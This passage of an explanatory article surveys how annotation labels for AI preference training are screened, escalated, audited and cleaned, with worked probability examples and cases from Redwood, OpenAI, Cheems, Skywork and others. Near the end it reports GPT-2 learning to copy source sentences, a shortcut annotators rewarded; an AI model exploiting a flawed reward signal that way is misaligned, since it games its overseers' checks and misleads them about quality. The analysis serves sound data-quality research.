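Redwood's test would turn away many good annotators, while OpenAI's would admit many mediocre ones. Admitting mediocre annotators is easier to correct later, provided that the checks continue. A strict test makes more sense if the items are so clear that a good annotator might be right 99% of the time, or if the company lets people study the guidelines and try again.

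### Did screening improve the labels?

The InstructGPT figures are evidence against treating agreement as proof of good screening. Ouyang and colleagues screened one group of annotators and hired another from the same vendors without screening. The unscreened annotators agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group. If the margins in the paper are standard errors, the gap is more than twice its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Screening may have selected people who noticed more problems and so had more to disagree about. The two groups may also have judged different responses. Either way, the higher figure doesn't show that the unscreened annotators were better.

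Stiennon and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They found that leaving out workers with poor agreement when training the reward model did not help. They also found that low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones but still better to keep than to drop. However, the workers had already passed an entry test, and the researchers were firing the weakest performers as they went. The results are therefore evidence against a second round of filtering, but they don't show whether the first was worthwhile.

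In the same project, the top tier had little authority on close comparisons. On the set of summaries that researchers had labelled most, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The difference is within the margin of error, so annotators matched researchers about as well as researchers matched each other. On the hardest comparisons, researchers agreed only about 65% of the time. When they discussed a comparison, agreement reached about 95%, which could mean that they had found the right answer together or that one had persuaded the other.

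If every researcher were this inconsistent, a 75% cut-off based on one researcher's answers would exclude some of that researcher's colleagues. An answer key is better when several researchers first answer alone and then discuss the items they disagree on.

Voting helped more than screening did. When three annotators judged the same pair of summaries, their most common answer matched the researchers' 77% of the time, up from 72% for a single annotator. If annotators and researchers all err independently at the same rate, 72% agreement means each person is right 83% of the time, and a majority of three would match a researcher 78% of the time, close to the observed 77%. Most of the disagreement therefore behaved like random error. These figures would not show a bias shared by annotators and researchers.

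The InstructGPT researchers amended their labelling instructions when these proved confusing, but they also changed the priorities between phases. Annotators put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A very helpful answer with an invented statistic could be the right choice in the first phase and the wrong one in the second. Annotators who followed the new instructions would then be marked down on gold questions from the first phase. A company that changes its guidelines has to recheck its answer key and record which version each label follows.

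Later OpenAI models can't be compared in this way. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers collect alignment data, finds no further information about how the company selected annotators for GPT-4 and later work.

### Tiered projects since 2025

*Cheems* (2025), which presents preference labels for Chinese reward models, describes a team of 29 full-time annotators with several tiers above them. Two annotators judge each prompt independently and have to reach 90% agreement. When they differ, they discuss the item and try to settle it by the guidelines rather than personal taste. Serious disagreements go to a data delivery team, then to a data operations team, and finally to the developers, who can offer further guidance.

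The finished labels go through separate checks. The delivery team checks 30% of them, the operations team independently checks 30%, and researchers validate the result. If both teams sample at random from the whole dataset, each label has a 51% chance of being checked by at least one team.

The tiers in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) rely more on financial incentives. Annotators score and correct a model's descriptions of video clips. They receive base pay plus a bonus for accurate work, which they lose if a reviewer has to fix their errors. After three good batches, or about 100 videos, an annotator can become a reviewer. Reviewers earn extra for fixing mistakes and pay a penalty if their correction turns out to be wrong. A third tier decides appeals from annotators, audits reviewers at random and chooses whom to promote. Training annotators upfront was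 the largest cost.

*Scalable multilingual PII annotation for responsible AI in LLMs* (2025) describes a more conventional hierarchy for labelling personal data in text. Candidates needed a quality score of at least 85% to start work. A quality assurance team reviewed their labels, and quality managers above that team monitored the work. The reviews gave each annotator a running score, which the managers used to decide who needed retraining, who should leave and who could take on more work.

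Other projects differ mainly in which items they pass to a higher tier. In *OSReward* (2026), which tests reward models on recordings of AI agents using computers, three graduate students judged each recording independently and wrote down their reasons. Disagreements went to three more experienced researchers, who could read those reasons before deciding. In *ReportLogic* (2026), which covers the logic of AI-written research reports, a subject expert with a PhD stepped in only if three annotators reached no majority or their disagreement revealed a real ambiguity. In *IF-RewardBench* (2026), which tests judgements about whether a model followed instructions, an inspector checked every item on which two annotators disagreed and about a third of those on which they agreed.

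### What escalation catches

To see how much these rules matter, suppose each item has a yes-or-no answer, each annotator independently mislabels 5% of items, and the adjudicator is always right.

| Rule | Items sent to the adjudicator | Wrong labels left |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator, no review | 0% | 5% |
| Two annotators, disagreements go up | 9.5% | 0.25% |
| Three annotators, majority wins | 0% | 0.73% |
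| Three annotators, any disagreement goes up | 14.3% | 0.01% |

With two annotators, the chance that exactly one is wrong is 2 × 5% × 95%, or 9.5%. The chance that both are wrong is 5% × 5%, or 0.25%. Items that both get wrong never reach the adjudicator, because the two annotators gave the same wrong answer.

The adjudicator also has to be more accurate than the annotators. Ziegler and colleagues describe the person who settled Redwood's disagreements as a more trusted auditor in one place and a third tiebreaker in others. If the third person is no more accurate than the first two, the rule is a majority vote, and 0.73% of the labels will be wrong.

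Sending every disagreement to an adjudicator protects a lone expert whom a majority vote would overrule. If five annotators judged the answer about group generators, the mathematician would lose a vote four to one. With an adjudicator, the mathematician's label would be enough to get the item reviewed, and a written reason like those in OSReward would explain what the other four had missed.

In practice, both annotators will be wrong on the same item more than 0.25% of the time, because some items are harder than others. Suppose annotators are wrong on 32% of the hardest tenth of items and on 2% of the rest. Their average error rate is still 5%, but both are now wrong on 1.1% of items. They also disagree slightly less often, on 7.9% of items, so a manager who watches only the disagreement rate would think the labels had improved.

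A misleading guideline is worse still, because when it leads both annotators to the same wrong label, they don't disagree and the adjudicator never sees the item. Suppose that a guideline leads everyone to the wrong answer on 200 of 10,000 items, and that annotators make independent errors on 5% of the rest. The adjudicator receives 931 disagreements, none of them from those 200 items. About 225 wrong labels never reach the adjudicator, including the 200 caused by the guideline and about 25 where both annotators happened to make the same error. Hiring more annotators would remove only those 25.

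Escalation also assumes that someone higher up can know the answer. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* discusses a 2022 DeepMind project in which annotators judged whether a response broke specific rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice". A trusted colleague can settle whether a response offered financial advice, but not whether a chatbot should have a rule against it.

### Auditing the labels on which people agree

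Finding shared errors requires a check on items that nobody disputed. The auditor takes a random sample of agreed items and labels them again. If 2% of the agreed labels are wrong, a sample of 149 has a 95% chance of including at least one error:

1 − 0.98^149 = 0.95

An auditor needs to check 299 randomly chosen items to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error when 1% of labels are wrong, and about 1,200 when 0.25% are. These figures assume that the auditor recognises every error. When 2% of labels are wrong, an auditor who recognises only 70% of errors needs 213 items instead of 149. An auditor who has misread a guideline in the same way as the annotators will miss the resulting errors, however large the sample.

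After finding a first error, an auditor should search for others like it. Suppose annotators have forgotten Redwood's rule that illness counts as an injury. An auditor who finds a mislabeled passage about a fever can search for words such as "fever" and "infection", which will turn up similar errors much faster than another random sample.

Labels that both annotators agreed on can still be wrong, and Redwood's ordinary test set allows an estimate of how many injuries were missed this way. Of its 100,033 passages, 2,447 ended up with an "injury" label. If all 391 disagreements were injuries that one annotator had missed, each annotator was missing about 9% of injuries. If they also worked independently, both would have missed about 19 more. That number falls to about 4 if only half of the disagreements were missed injuries. It could be higher if some injuries were subtle, because both annotators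 would tend to miss the same ones.

Those missed injuries would count as harmless passages, so a detector would not be penalised for letting them through. Redwood's four detectors each missed only 2 or 3 of the 2,447 injuries, so even a few wrong labels could have changed the results, though they would hardly matter for a detector that missed hundreds. Redwood audited some labels, but Ziegler and colleagues' account of the labelling process doesn't give the size of the audit or the number of errors it found.

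IF-RewardBench routinely audits items on which its annotators agree. Its two annotators agreed 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.67, so the inspector checked the 8% on which they differed and a third of the rest, or about 39% of all items. A third is a large sample, so if 1% of the agreed labels in it are wrong, roughly 1% of the unchecked ones probably are too, and the team can decide whether to check them.

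An audit is more convincing if the auditors can't see the labels they are checking. In *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a test of how chatbots handle unsafe requests in Chinese, models propose most of the labels. Three safety experts then inspect samples of the items the models agreed on as well as those they disagreed on. Each expert labels an item alone before comparing answers with the others, and their final decision overrides the models' labels.

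*EHR-Bench* (2026), a Chinese test of AI systems for recruitment, reports that 395 of 400 records were correct in its final audit. With a sample of this size, the true error rate could plausibly be between 0.4% and 2.9%. The audit result also depends on who did the audit, because people who had helped to write or apply the guidelines could repeat any mistake in them.

### Reviewers who share the mistake

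Many projects recruit reviewers from among their annotators, which makes a shared mistake more likely. For *BD-HazardVLM* (2026), a set of 500 road scenes from Bangladesh for testing AI systems, four students labelled 125 images each, and two of them then reviewed all 500. Half of the labels thus came from the reviewers themselves, and at most one other reviewer could question each of those. The project lead made the final decision when discussion failed. No two people labelled the same image independently, so the researchers could not calculate agreement, and they warn readers not to treat the more subjective labels as a human consensus.

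Promotion can have a similar effect. In the video project, annotators become reviewers by doing work that existing reviewers approve of. This selects for people who know the rules well, but it also favors those who have picked up any bad habits the reviewers have. An outsider who labels a small sample each month using only the written guidelines would be more likely to notice such habits.

Even excellent reviewers can't fix an error that happens outside the labels, such as a missing answer option. Redwood's guidelines allowed annotators to answer "unsure", but the ordinary test set lacked that option because of a miscommunication with the vendor. The researchers then removed it from the rewritten passages to keep the two sets consistent, so annotators had to mark many borderline rewrites as injuries. An auditor checking the "yes" and "no" labels would have found nothing wrong, since each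 was a reasonable choice between the two available answers. Someone from Redwood could have caught the missing option by labelling a few test passages in the vendor's interface before the work began.

### Reviewers who approve too easily

A reviewer's fastest option is usually to approve the label. Like an annotator who accepts every AI draft, a reviewer who approves everything will also look accurate when most labels are correct. A company that pays per item or ranks reviewers by accuracy would therefore reward reviewers for approving labels without checking them.

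Several projects try to make approval less automatic. In *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), a system for testing AI applications, reviewers see a model's suggested label but have to choose their own from the full list instead of just clicking "approve" or "reject". This adds a moment of thought, although a reviewer in a hurry can still copy the suggestion. ReportLogic fixed its annotators' pay in advance, whatever labels they gave. This removes the reward for a particular answer but doesn't give annotators a reason to check more carefully.

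The video project pays reviewers more when they find more errors. The base rate for a set of captions is $15 if the annotator was at least 90% accurate and rises in steps to $35 if the annotator was at most 30% accurate. This compensates reviewers for the extra work of fixing bad captions, but it also gives them a reason to find fault with good ones. The penalty for wrong corrections is supposed to prevent that.

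Whether the penalty works depends on how often someone catches a wrong correction. Suppose that the bonus for a good correction equals the penalty for a bad one, and that a is the chance that an audit or appeal exposes a bad one. A reviewer who cares only about money gains by changing a label whenever the probability that it is wrong exceeds:

a / (1 + a)

If audits and appeals catch only 10% of bad corrections, this threshold is 9%, so the reviewer would profit from changing labels that are 90% likely to be right. If audits and appeals catch half, the threshold is 33%, and it reaches 50% only if they catch every bad correction. A larger penalty would allow fewer audits. With a catch rate of 10%, a penalty ten times the bonus would raise the threshold to 50%, though few people would want to review on those terms.

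Appeals are useful here because annotators lose their bonus when a reviewer corrects them, which gives them a reason to challenge bad corrections. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) describes a gentler version from an earlier OpenAI project, in which a second annotator often gave detailed feedback on the first one's work and the first could respond. Annotators can't appeal against a bad approval and have no reason to, so only an audit will find an error that both the annotator and the reviewer let through.

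### When disputes outnumber the reviewers

A group of final judges large enough for one type of label can be far too small for another. On Redwood's ordinary passages, about 100,000 pairs of injury labels produced 391 disputes. Annotators who compared summaries in the 2020 project agreed 72% of the time, so 100,000 comparisons with two labels each would produce 28,000 disputes. At two minutes per dispute, one judge would need 13 hours to settle the disputes over injuries and about 930 hours to settle those over summaries.

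If 280 disputes arrive each day and the top-tier adjudicators settle 200, the backlog will reach 1,600 after four working weeks. The people responsible may then rush or hand decisions to someone less qualified, which defeats the purpose of having a top tier. It would be better to send up only the disputes that matter most, such as safety cases or those where both annotators were confident, and to keep both labels for the rest.

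EHR-Bench leaves unresolved cases pending, without a final label. This keeps guesses out of the finished data, but a project that does it often will end up with a test of mostly easy cases.

Cheems reports that it had too few reviewers. Its 29 annotators each completed about 40 three-way comparisons a day. If two annotators labeled each comparison, the whole group would finish about 580 a day, and a 30% check would cover 174. If reviewers redid each comparison from scratch at the annotators' pace, each checking team would need four or five people, or about 15 to check everything.

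The researchers chose what they call single-blind review because experienced reviewers were scarce and they wanted to check as many labels as possible. This seems to mean that reviewers could see the labels they were checking. Seeing the labels saves time, but it may make it harder for reviewers to imagine a different answer.

### Who checks the checkers

Cheems addresses this weakness by hiding known items in the reviewers' work. The teams first agree on the right labels for a set of samples, then regularly mix these samples into the review tasks and add new ones as the project continues. A known item tests a reviewer only if it is shown with a wrong label, as with planted errors in an AI's drafts. If a reviewer sees 20 planted errors and catches 10, they are probably missing about 30% to 70% of similar errors in the real data. This estimate is rough, but it is enough to identify a reviewer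 who isn't checking the labels.

Later stages can also reject labels that earlier reviewers approved. The researchers argue that this encourages each team to make its own assessment, but it might instead lead reviewers to rely on later teams to catch what they missed. The known items would help detect this, since reviewers who relied on others would catch fewer planted errors over time.

A program can find some contradictions without a reviewer. If an annotator prefers response A to B, B to C, and C to A, no ranking can satisfy all three labels. Cheems uses a program that finds such loops and treats the responses in them as equally good. About 20% of the human judgements in one part of its test set conflicted with the resulting rankings, as did 22% in the other part. Many of these conflicts may have been close calls rather than careless labels, but they suggest that many inconsistencies can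 remain after several layers of review.

No one reviews the final judges' decisions, so the best safeguard is to publish the difficult ones. Ziegler and colleagues did this for the four ordinary test passages on which at least one of their detectors had missed an injury. They considered only one a clear case, in which a character compares herself to someone who has died. In another, a character tells Logan, "You didn't look so good last time I saw you." The researchers thought this probably implied an injury or illness but noted that Logan might have been drunk.

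Their final detector missed two passages involving injury: the one about Logan and one that only hints at a past death. A more lenient judge could have marked both as harmless, which would have given the detector a perfect score on that test set.

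## Using models to find suspect labels

Ziegler and colleagues reread those four passages because a detector had contradicted the label. Developers can search a whole dataset the same way. They train a model on the labels, look for items where it confidently predicts a different answer from the annotator's, and send those items to a person for review. If most labels are right and the errors are random, the model learns the pattern in the right labels, and its predictions differ from the wrong ones.

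Agreement checks miss items with a single label, as *Generalizable Error Modeling for Human Data Annotation* (2023) points out, but a model can check those too.

### Confident learning

Many later tools build on a method from Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*. It works in five steps:

1. Split the data into four parts. Train a model on three of them and use it to predict the labels in the fourth. Repeat until every item has a prediction from a model that never saw its label.
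2. For each class, take the items with that label and average the probability that the model gives to it. This average is the threshold for the class.
3. For each item, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold. If the most probable of these is not the recorded label, the item is a suspect.
4. Count the suspects for each combination of recorded label and likely true label, and use the counts to estimate how common each kind of error is.
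5. Remove the suspects and train the final model on the rest, with extra weight for classes that lost many items.

The first step is there because a model can memorise the labels it trains on, including the wrong ones.

The thresholds are useful when one class is rare. Suppose a model classifies messages as harmful or harmless. On messages that annotators labelled harmful, it gives "harmful" an average probability of only 60%, because it was trained on few examples. On messages they labelled harmless, it gives "harmless" an average of 95%. These averages are the thresholds. A message labelled harmless is suspect if the model gives it a 65% chance of being harmful, which is above 60%, but a message labelled harmful is not suspect if the model gives it an 80% chance of being harmless, which is below 95%. A simpler rule that flagged every label that differed from the model's prediction would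 flag both, including many correct labels from annotators who had spotted a rare harm.

Northcutt and colleagues found label errors in several well-known image datasets, including one that researchers had presumed error-free. They also proved that their method identifies the label errors exactly, provided that the model's predictions are good enough and that the chance of an error depends only on the item's true class. For example, a leopard may be more likely to be mislabeled "jaguar" than "bathtub", but every leopard must have the same chance of being mislabeled "jaguar".

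Preference labels break this second condition. The classes are usually just "A" and "B", so the condition would require annotators to err as often on obvious pairs as on close ones, and as often when the better response is short as when it is long. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) describes an error-tolerant training method that lets the chance of a wrong label vary with features such as the difference in length between the two responses.

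Even for pictures, the labels the method flags may differ from the errors that people see. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) compared the two on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and found that they did not match well.

### Ranking preference pairs with reward models

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, applied the idea to about 170,000 comparisons that Anthropic had released from its 2022 project. They trained ten reward models on the same labels, in a different order each time. For each pair, they then calculated what they call preference strength:

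strength = average over the ten models of [r(chosen response) − r(rejected response)]

A negative strength means that the models, on average, favour the response that the annotator rejected. About 25% of the training pairs had one, even though the models had trained on those very labels. One pair near zero offers two almost identical replies to a request for a running routine: "What kind of running are you interested in?" and "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?" At the other end, with a strength of 9.16, one response refuses to give out a singer's home address and the other supplies it. (Pairs like this last one are also what a reward model would pick as gold questions.)

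To check the ranking, the researchers had GPT-4 label the pairs that they had kept back for validation.

| Group of validation pairs | GPT-4 agrees with the annotator |
|---|---|
| 500 with the lowest strength | 16.4% |
| Strength near zero | 54.4% |
| 500 with the highest strength | 95.6% |

If GPT-4's judgments were all correct, flipping the 500 labels with the lowest scores would correct 418 of them and make the other 82 wrong, while flipping those with scores near zero would not help.

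Wang and colleagues next split the training data into ten equal groups by strength and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on either of the two lowest groups predicted the validation labels worse than random guessing. Models trained on the next two did about as well as guessing, and the rest did much better. Flipping the labels in the two lowest groups made them useful training data.

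This result is weaker than it looks. The lowest groups contain the pairs that contradict the common pattern, while most of the validation labels follow that pattern because they come from the same annotators. A model trained only on those pairs would predict the validation labels badly even if every pair were labeled correctly. GPT-4's labels are better evidence because they come from outside the dataset, though they may reflect some of the same preferences as the annotators' labels.

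Whether cleaning helped on the full dataset also depended on the validation labels. Reward models trained without any cleaning did best when judged by the original labels, but those trained on flipped or softened labels were more stable and did better overall when judged by GPT-4's labels. Leaving out the weakest pairs stopped validation accuracy from falling as training went on, while a model that started with them needed a lot of good data to recover.

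Finally, they trained chatbots with the new reward models and had GPT-4 compare the responses. The chatbots improved clearly on harmful requests and less on ordinary ones. However, one of the four methods behind this improvement changed no labels and only trained the reward model to score strong pairs further apart, so cleaning can't account for all of the improvement.

### Flip or remove?

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) tested 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four datasets. They trained Llama3-8B on each cleaned dataset by direct preference optimization and scored its responses with a separate reward model. The table gives the average scores for two of the methods. "Reward gap" is the approach from "Secrets of RLHF", with eight models trained on the dataset itself. "Majority vote" uses six public reward models trained elsewhere and treats a label as suspect if more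 than half of them contradict it.

| Treatment | HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Reward gap, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Majority vote, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority vote, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

Yeh and Li tested five of the methods in two versions, one that removes the suspects and one that flips them, and compared each version with no cleaning 20 times. Removing the suspects gave a higher score than no cleaning in 13 of the 20 comparisons, and flipping them did so in only 3. For the reward gap, they tried changing 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the data and reported the best result, so the figures for flipping are generous.

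Much of the difference depends on how many of the suspect labels are actually wrong. If 40% are wrong, flipping all of them leaves 60% wrong, while removing them leaves none. Flipping improves the labels only if more than half of the suspects are wrong, and even then some errors remain. Removal also discards good data, but this matters less in a large dataset.

On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing only the pairs that all six public models contradicted gave a score of 3.27, about half the score for no cleaning. Removing those pairs along with others that a majority contradicted gave 8.48. Label quality alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference, so individual scores may vary a lot by chance between training runs. Reward models also supplied both the majority vote and the final scores, which could favour majority-vote cleaning if the models tend to rate responses similarly.

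### When annotators share a bias

A model that has learned the annotators' shared habits can flag a careful dissenter and pass the mistake that everyone else made.

To see how badly this can fail, suppose that 70% of annotators always prefer the longer response, whether or not it is correct, and the other 30% always choose the correct one. Each of 10,000 pairs gets one label. The longer response is correct in half of the pairs and the shorter one in the rest. The model is as good as possible, so it detects both length and correctness and predicts exactly how often annotators choose each response.

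| Correct response | Annotator's choice | Pairs | Is the label right? | Probability the model gives to this label | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | Longer | 5,000 | Yes | 100% | No |
| Shorter | Longer | 3,500 | No | 70% | No |
| Shorter | Shorter | 1,500 | Yes | 30% | Yes |

The model flags 1,500 labels, all of them correct, and misses all 3,500 errors. Flipping the flagged labels would raise the error rate from 35% to 50%, and removing them would raise it to 41%. A worse model that used only length would flag the same 1,500 labels with more confidence.

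Using ten models doesn't help if all ten train on these labels. Confident learning in its usual form flags no labels here. With the responses in shuffled positions, the threshold for both "A" and "B" is 79%, and the model never contradicts a label with more than 70% confidence.

The model's predictions still contain some information about the errors. The model gives the shorter response a 30% chance when that response is correct and no chance when it isn't. The 3,500 errors are among the pairs in which the shorter response gets an unusually high probability, but a researcher would have to suspect a length bias to look there. Real models also learn these differences much less precisely.

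Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, make the same objection to repeated checks. In their example, an annotator prefers a longer but incorrect response, and a second judge approves the label because they share that preference. If a label starts with a 50% chance of being right, and each independent judge approves 80% of right labels and 20% of wrong ones, two approvals raise the chance to 94% and five raise it to 99.9%. If the judges share a bias that makes them approve wrong labels as often as right ones, the chance stays at 50% no matter how many approve. Yang and colleagues prove that a method that wrongly assumes independence can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label.

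Their alternative tracks two possibilities together: that the label is right and that a shared bias is supporting it. It can then stop asking for approvals and pay for a fresh label or a final judge. In simulations where shared bias made repeated checks unreliable, this cut the combined cost of checks and errors by about 5% compared with tracking the two possibilities separately. The gain is modest, and the method requires knowing in advance how strongly each bias affects the judges.

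A model can also flag a sincere minority view as an error. *VariErr NLI* (2024) tests whether error-detection methods can tell such views from mistakes. In its dataset, some labels are wrong and others differ because a sentence has more than one plausible reading.

### Starting from a small verified set

A model is less likely to repeat the annotators' bias if it is trained on labels that more careful people have verified. Suppose experts label a small sample of pairs without favouring length, and a model trained on their labels picks the correct response 80% of the time, whichever response is longer. On the same 10,000 pairs, it flags 4,100 labels, of which 2,800 are wrong. The table shows the share of wrong labels after each treatment, assuming human reviewers always find the right answer.

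| What happens to flagged labels | Model trained on the biased labels | Model trained on verified labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35% | 35% |
| Flipped | 50% | 20% |
| Removed | 41% | 12% |
| Reviewed by a person | 35% | 7% |

The best-known project of this kind is *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), for which Liu, Zeng and colleagues at Skywork AI assembled 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. In the first stage, which covered about a million pairs, human annotators verified a "gold" set under a strict protocol. They had to check facts with a search engine, and they could consult AI assistants but not leave the decision to them. Language models then labelled more pairs, using similar gold examples as a guide. The researchers trained a reward model on those labels, tested it on the gold set, and looked for new pairs similar to the ones it got wrong. They ran this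 cycle eight times.

In the second stage, the reward model checked tens of millions of pairs without human annotation. One rule kept a pair without further checks if the model gave its existing label a probability above 50%, and language models decided the rest. Another rule compared labels with a second reward model trained only on human-verified data. Because the pairs in this stage had not come with human labels, the pipeline mostly used a little human work to check a lot of AI work.

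The comparison with uncurated data comes from an earlier version with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve the initial reward model, while adding curated pairs kept improving it. A reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on a curated sample of about 290,000 pairs (1.8% of the total), beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion.

Liu and colleagues also compared parts of the first stage. When language models curated the new pairs without human guidance, the average benchmark score rose by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Human curation raised it by 2.3 points. Giving the language models similar gold examples raised the score 0.9 points above the unguided result.

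Human checks may add very little if annotators lack time or tools. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4. This 0.4-point gain is smaller than the 0.6 points by which the test's three sets of pairs could differ anyway. Annotators who also received notes on what a good answer needed reached 72.1, and those who followed the full protocol with search engines and other tools reached 74.2.

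Skywork's researchers also flipped the labels on discarded pairs and added the pairs back, which raised their best model's average score from 85.8 to 88.6. Yeh and Li found that flipping usually did harm. One likely reason for the difference is that Skywork's discarded pairs had failed several checks tied to human-verified labels, so well over half of their labels may have been wrong. The evidence for these corrections comes mainly from benchmark scores rather than from people checking how many were right.

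The 50% rule leaves the pipeline open to the main objection. In the length example, the biased model gives each of the 3,500 wrong labels a probability of 70%, so the rule would keep them all. Skywork's reward models learn from human-guided labels, which protects against the bias only to the extent that the people who made the gold set, and the AI assistants they consulted, were free of it.

### Pipelines from 2026

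*ProofVerifier* (2026) describes a pipeline with a clearer human check. Language models judged whether written mathematical proofs were correct, and the researchers kept a proof only if all five judgments agreed. They sorted the proofs into 30 slices according to how they had produced them, and people audited samples from each. The auditors rejected 12 of the slices, so unanimous agreement between the models did not guarantee that a slice was reliable. The final training set has 20,904 labelled proofs and took less than 100 hours of human work, compared with an estimated 1,200 hours or more for labelling everything by hand. The pipeline saves time by trusting the rest of a slice once its sample passes, so a rare kind of error inside an accepted slice could survive.

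*AURA* (2026) directs human effort to individual labels instead. It starts with a small set of AI preference labels that people have confirmed, estimates the chance that each remaining label matches what a person would choose, and uses a limited review budget to check some of them. The results of each review are used in the next round of estimates.

A model can also extend a small set of human labels to a larger dataset without any review. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, on 500 human labels and used it to label a much larger set. On Anthropic's data, training on the probe's labels worked about as well as training on between 1,000 and 2,500 of the original labels. Across datasets, it only occasionally beat training on the full original set.

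### Sending flags to people

The usual reply to the objection about shared bias is that flagged labels should be reviewed, not corrected automatically. Review prevents wrong corrections but doesn't find errors the model never flags. In the example about length, a careful reviewer would keep all 1,500 flagged labels, but the 3,500 errors would remain. A random audit of just 100 labels would find about 35 errors.

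Review works better when the errors are omissions. For *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators labelled more than 10,000 messages for what they reveal about the speaker, and an expert later re-examined the messages where a language model disagreed with the annotators. For eight of the nine kinds of label, more than 90% of the labels the annotators had given were right, but for most kinds they had found only around half of the cases. For example, they missed a message that said, in Italian, "This doesn't look vegetarian!" The estimate of one half covers only the disputed messages, so the annotators probably did better overall.

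*JuICE* (2026) uses a stricter rule for cultural and language errors in chatbot responses. Two native speakers and two AI judges look for errors separately. If one speaker finds an error, the other must confirm it, and if an AI judge finds one, both speakers must confirm it. This rule excludes most false alarms but may also exclude real errors that only one speaker recognises.

All of these designs depend on reviewers who are willing to say when a model is wrong. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this in an experiment with 2,784 people. Each person looked at ten tables from company reports, each with a suggested figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions, and decided whether the figure was correct. Participants believed the suggestions came from an AI system, but the researchers had written them to imitate real AI errors. The researchers scored the answers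 for the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong suggestion.

Half of the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. The extra work made them more reluctant to reject suggestions, so they accepted more wrong ones than the other participants did, as the researchers had predicted, but also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but there was no difference in a statistical model that allowed for people's backgrounds. Beck and colleagues suggest that one group should judge the suggestions and another should correct the rejected ones.

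People's attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than their demographics did. Those who were more sceptical caught more errors and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. This is a correlation among the 1,230 participants who had completed a survey about AI a week earlier, so something else about sceptical people may explain it. Four of the seven suggestions were wrong, which also favoured sceptics. Someone who rejected every suggestion would have scored 57%. If 95% of suggestions had been right, scepticism might have lowered accuracy.

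The experiment also tested a bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants and made the first three suggestions either all right or all wrong, but neither change had a clear effect. The kind of error mattered far more. Participants caught 82% of misspelled or invented figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they couldn't recognise without applying the rules in the instructions. No group worked without suggestions, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better without them.

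These results are relevant to flagged labels because a reviewer who sees that a model disagrees with an annotator is also judging an AI suggestion. If the reviewers in the length example resisted only 31% of the model's false flags, the rate for errors that depended on the rules, they would overturn 1,035 of the 1,500 correct labels. Their review would raise the dataset's error rate from 35% to 45%.

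Blind audits like those in *Who Judges the Judges?* would also suit flagged items, because reviewers can't defer to a model whose answer they don't see. Mixing in some unflagged items keeps reviewers from assuming that every item is wrong. It also gives them a chance to find errors that the model shares with the annotators. In the length example, about 41 of 100 random unflagged labels would be wrong.

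## Catching problems early

Even a good audit comes too late for labels that a model has already been trained on. Suppose 50 annotators each label 200 items a day, one item in ten involves a refusal, and everyone has misread the rule on refusals. Each day adds 1,000 wrong labels. If the project lead notices after one day, the annotators can redo that day's refusals in under an hour. After three working weeks, there are 15,000 wrong labels, and unless someone recorded which items involve refusals, the team has to search all 150,000 items to find them. Anyone who has trained a reward model on the labels must retrain it, along with any chatbot trained on its scores.

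### Labelling while the model trains

OpenAI ran into this problem in its 2019 project with GPT-2, an early language model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* describes how the researchers collected labels for summaries while the model was still training. Scale AI's annotators picked the best of four summaries, and the researchers retrained the reward model on the growing set of labels 19 times during a run. This kept the reward model up to date as GPT-2's writing changed, but it left very little time to check the labels. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) puts the usual gap between generating a text and receiving its label at about 30 minutes.

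By the time Scale AI identified a worker whose labels were poor, the reward model might already have learned from some of them. The researchers often noticed a drop in quality only after a training run had finished, sometimes well after.

They also missed a shortcut. The instructions told annotators to penalise inaccurate summaries but didn't mention copying. GPT-2 learned to copy whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Annotators preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of comparisons for Reddit and 84% for news. The researchers disagreed, finding the human summaries accurate and better at conveying the main message. They suspected that some annotators were choosing whatever looked copied, which is much faster than checking whether a summary is true.

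Copying does have an advantage in accuracy. When the researchers checked 60 of the model's summaries, 55 were accurate, compared with 27 of 60 from a version trained on human-written examples. Annotators who cared only about accuracy would therefore often have chosen the copied text. But accuracy doesn't explain why the annotators preferred it to human summaries that were also accurate.

A daily count of how often annotators chose the most heavily copied summary could have led researchers to ask much earlier whether annotators favored copying. In the follow-up project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, researchers monitored their agreement with annotators throughout and checked that their models weren't just producing longer or more heavily copied summaries.

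The 2019 team concluded that it should have worked in batches. Annotators would label one batch, and researchers would train the reward model on it, then keep the reward model fixed while training the language model. The next batch would come from the improved language model. The gaps between batches would give researchers time to find poor labels before using them.

### A stop button for annotators

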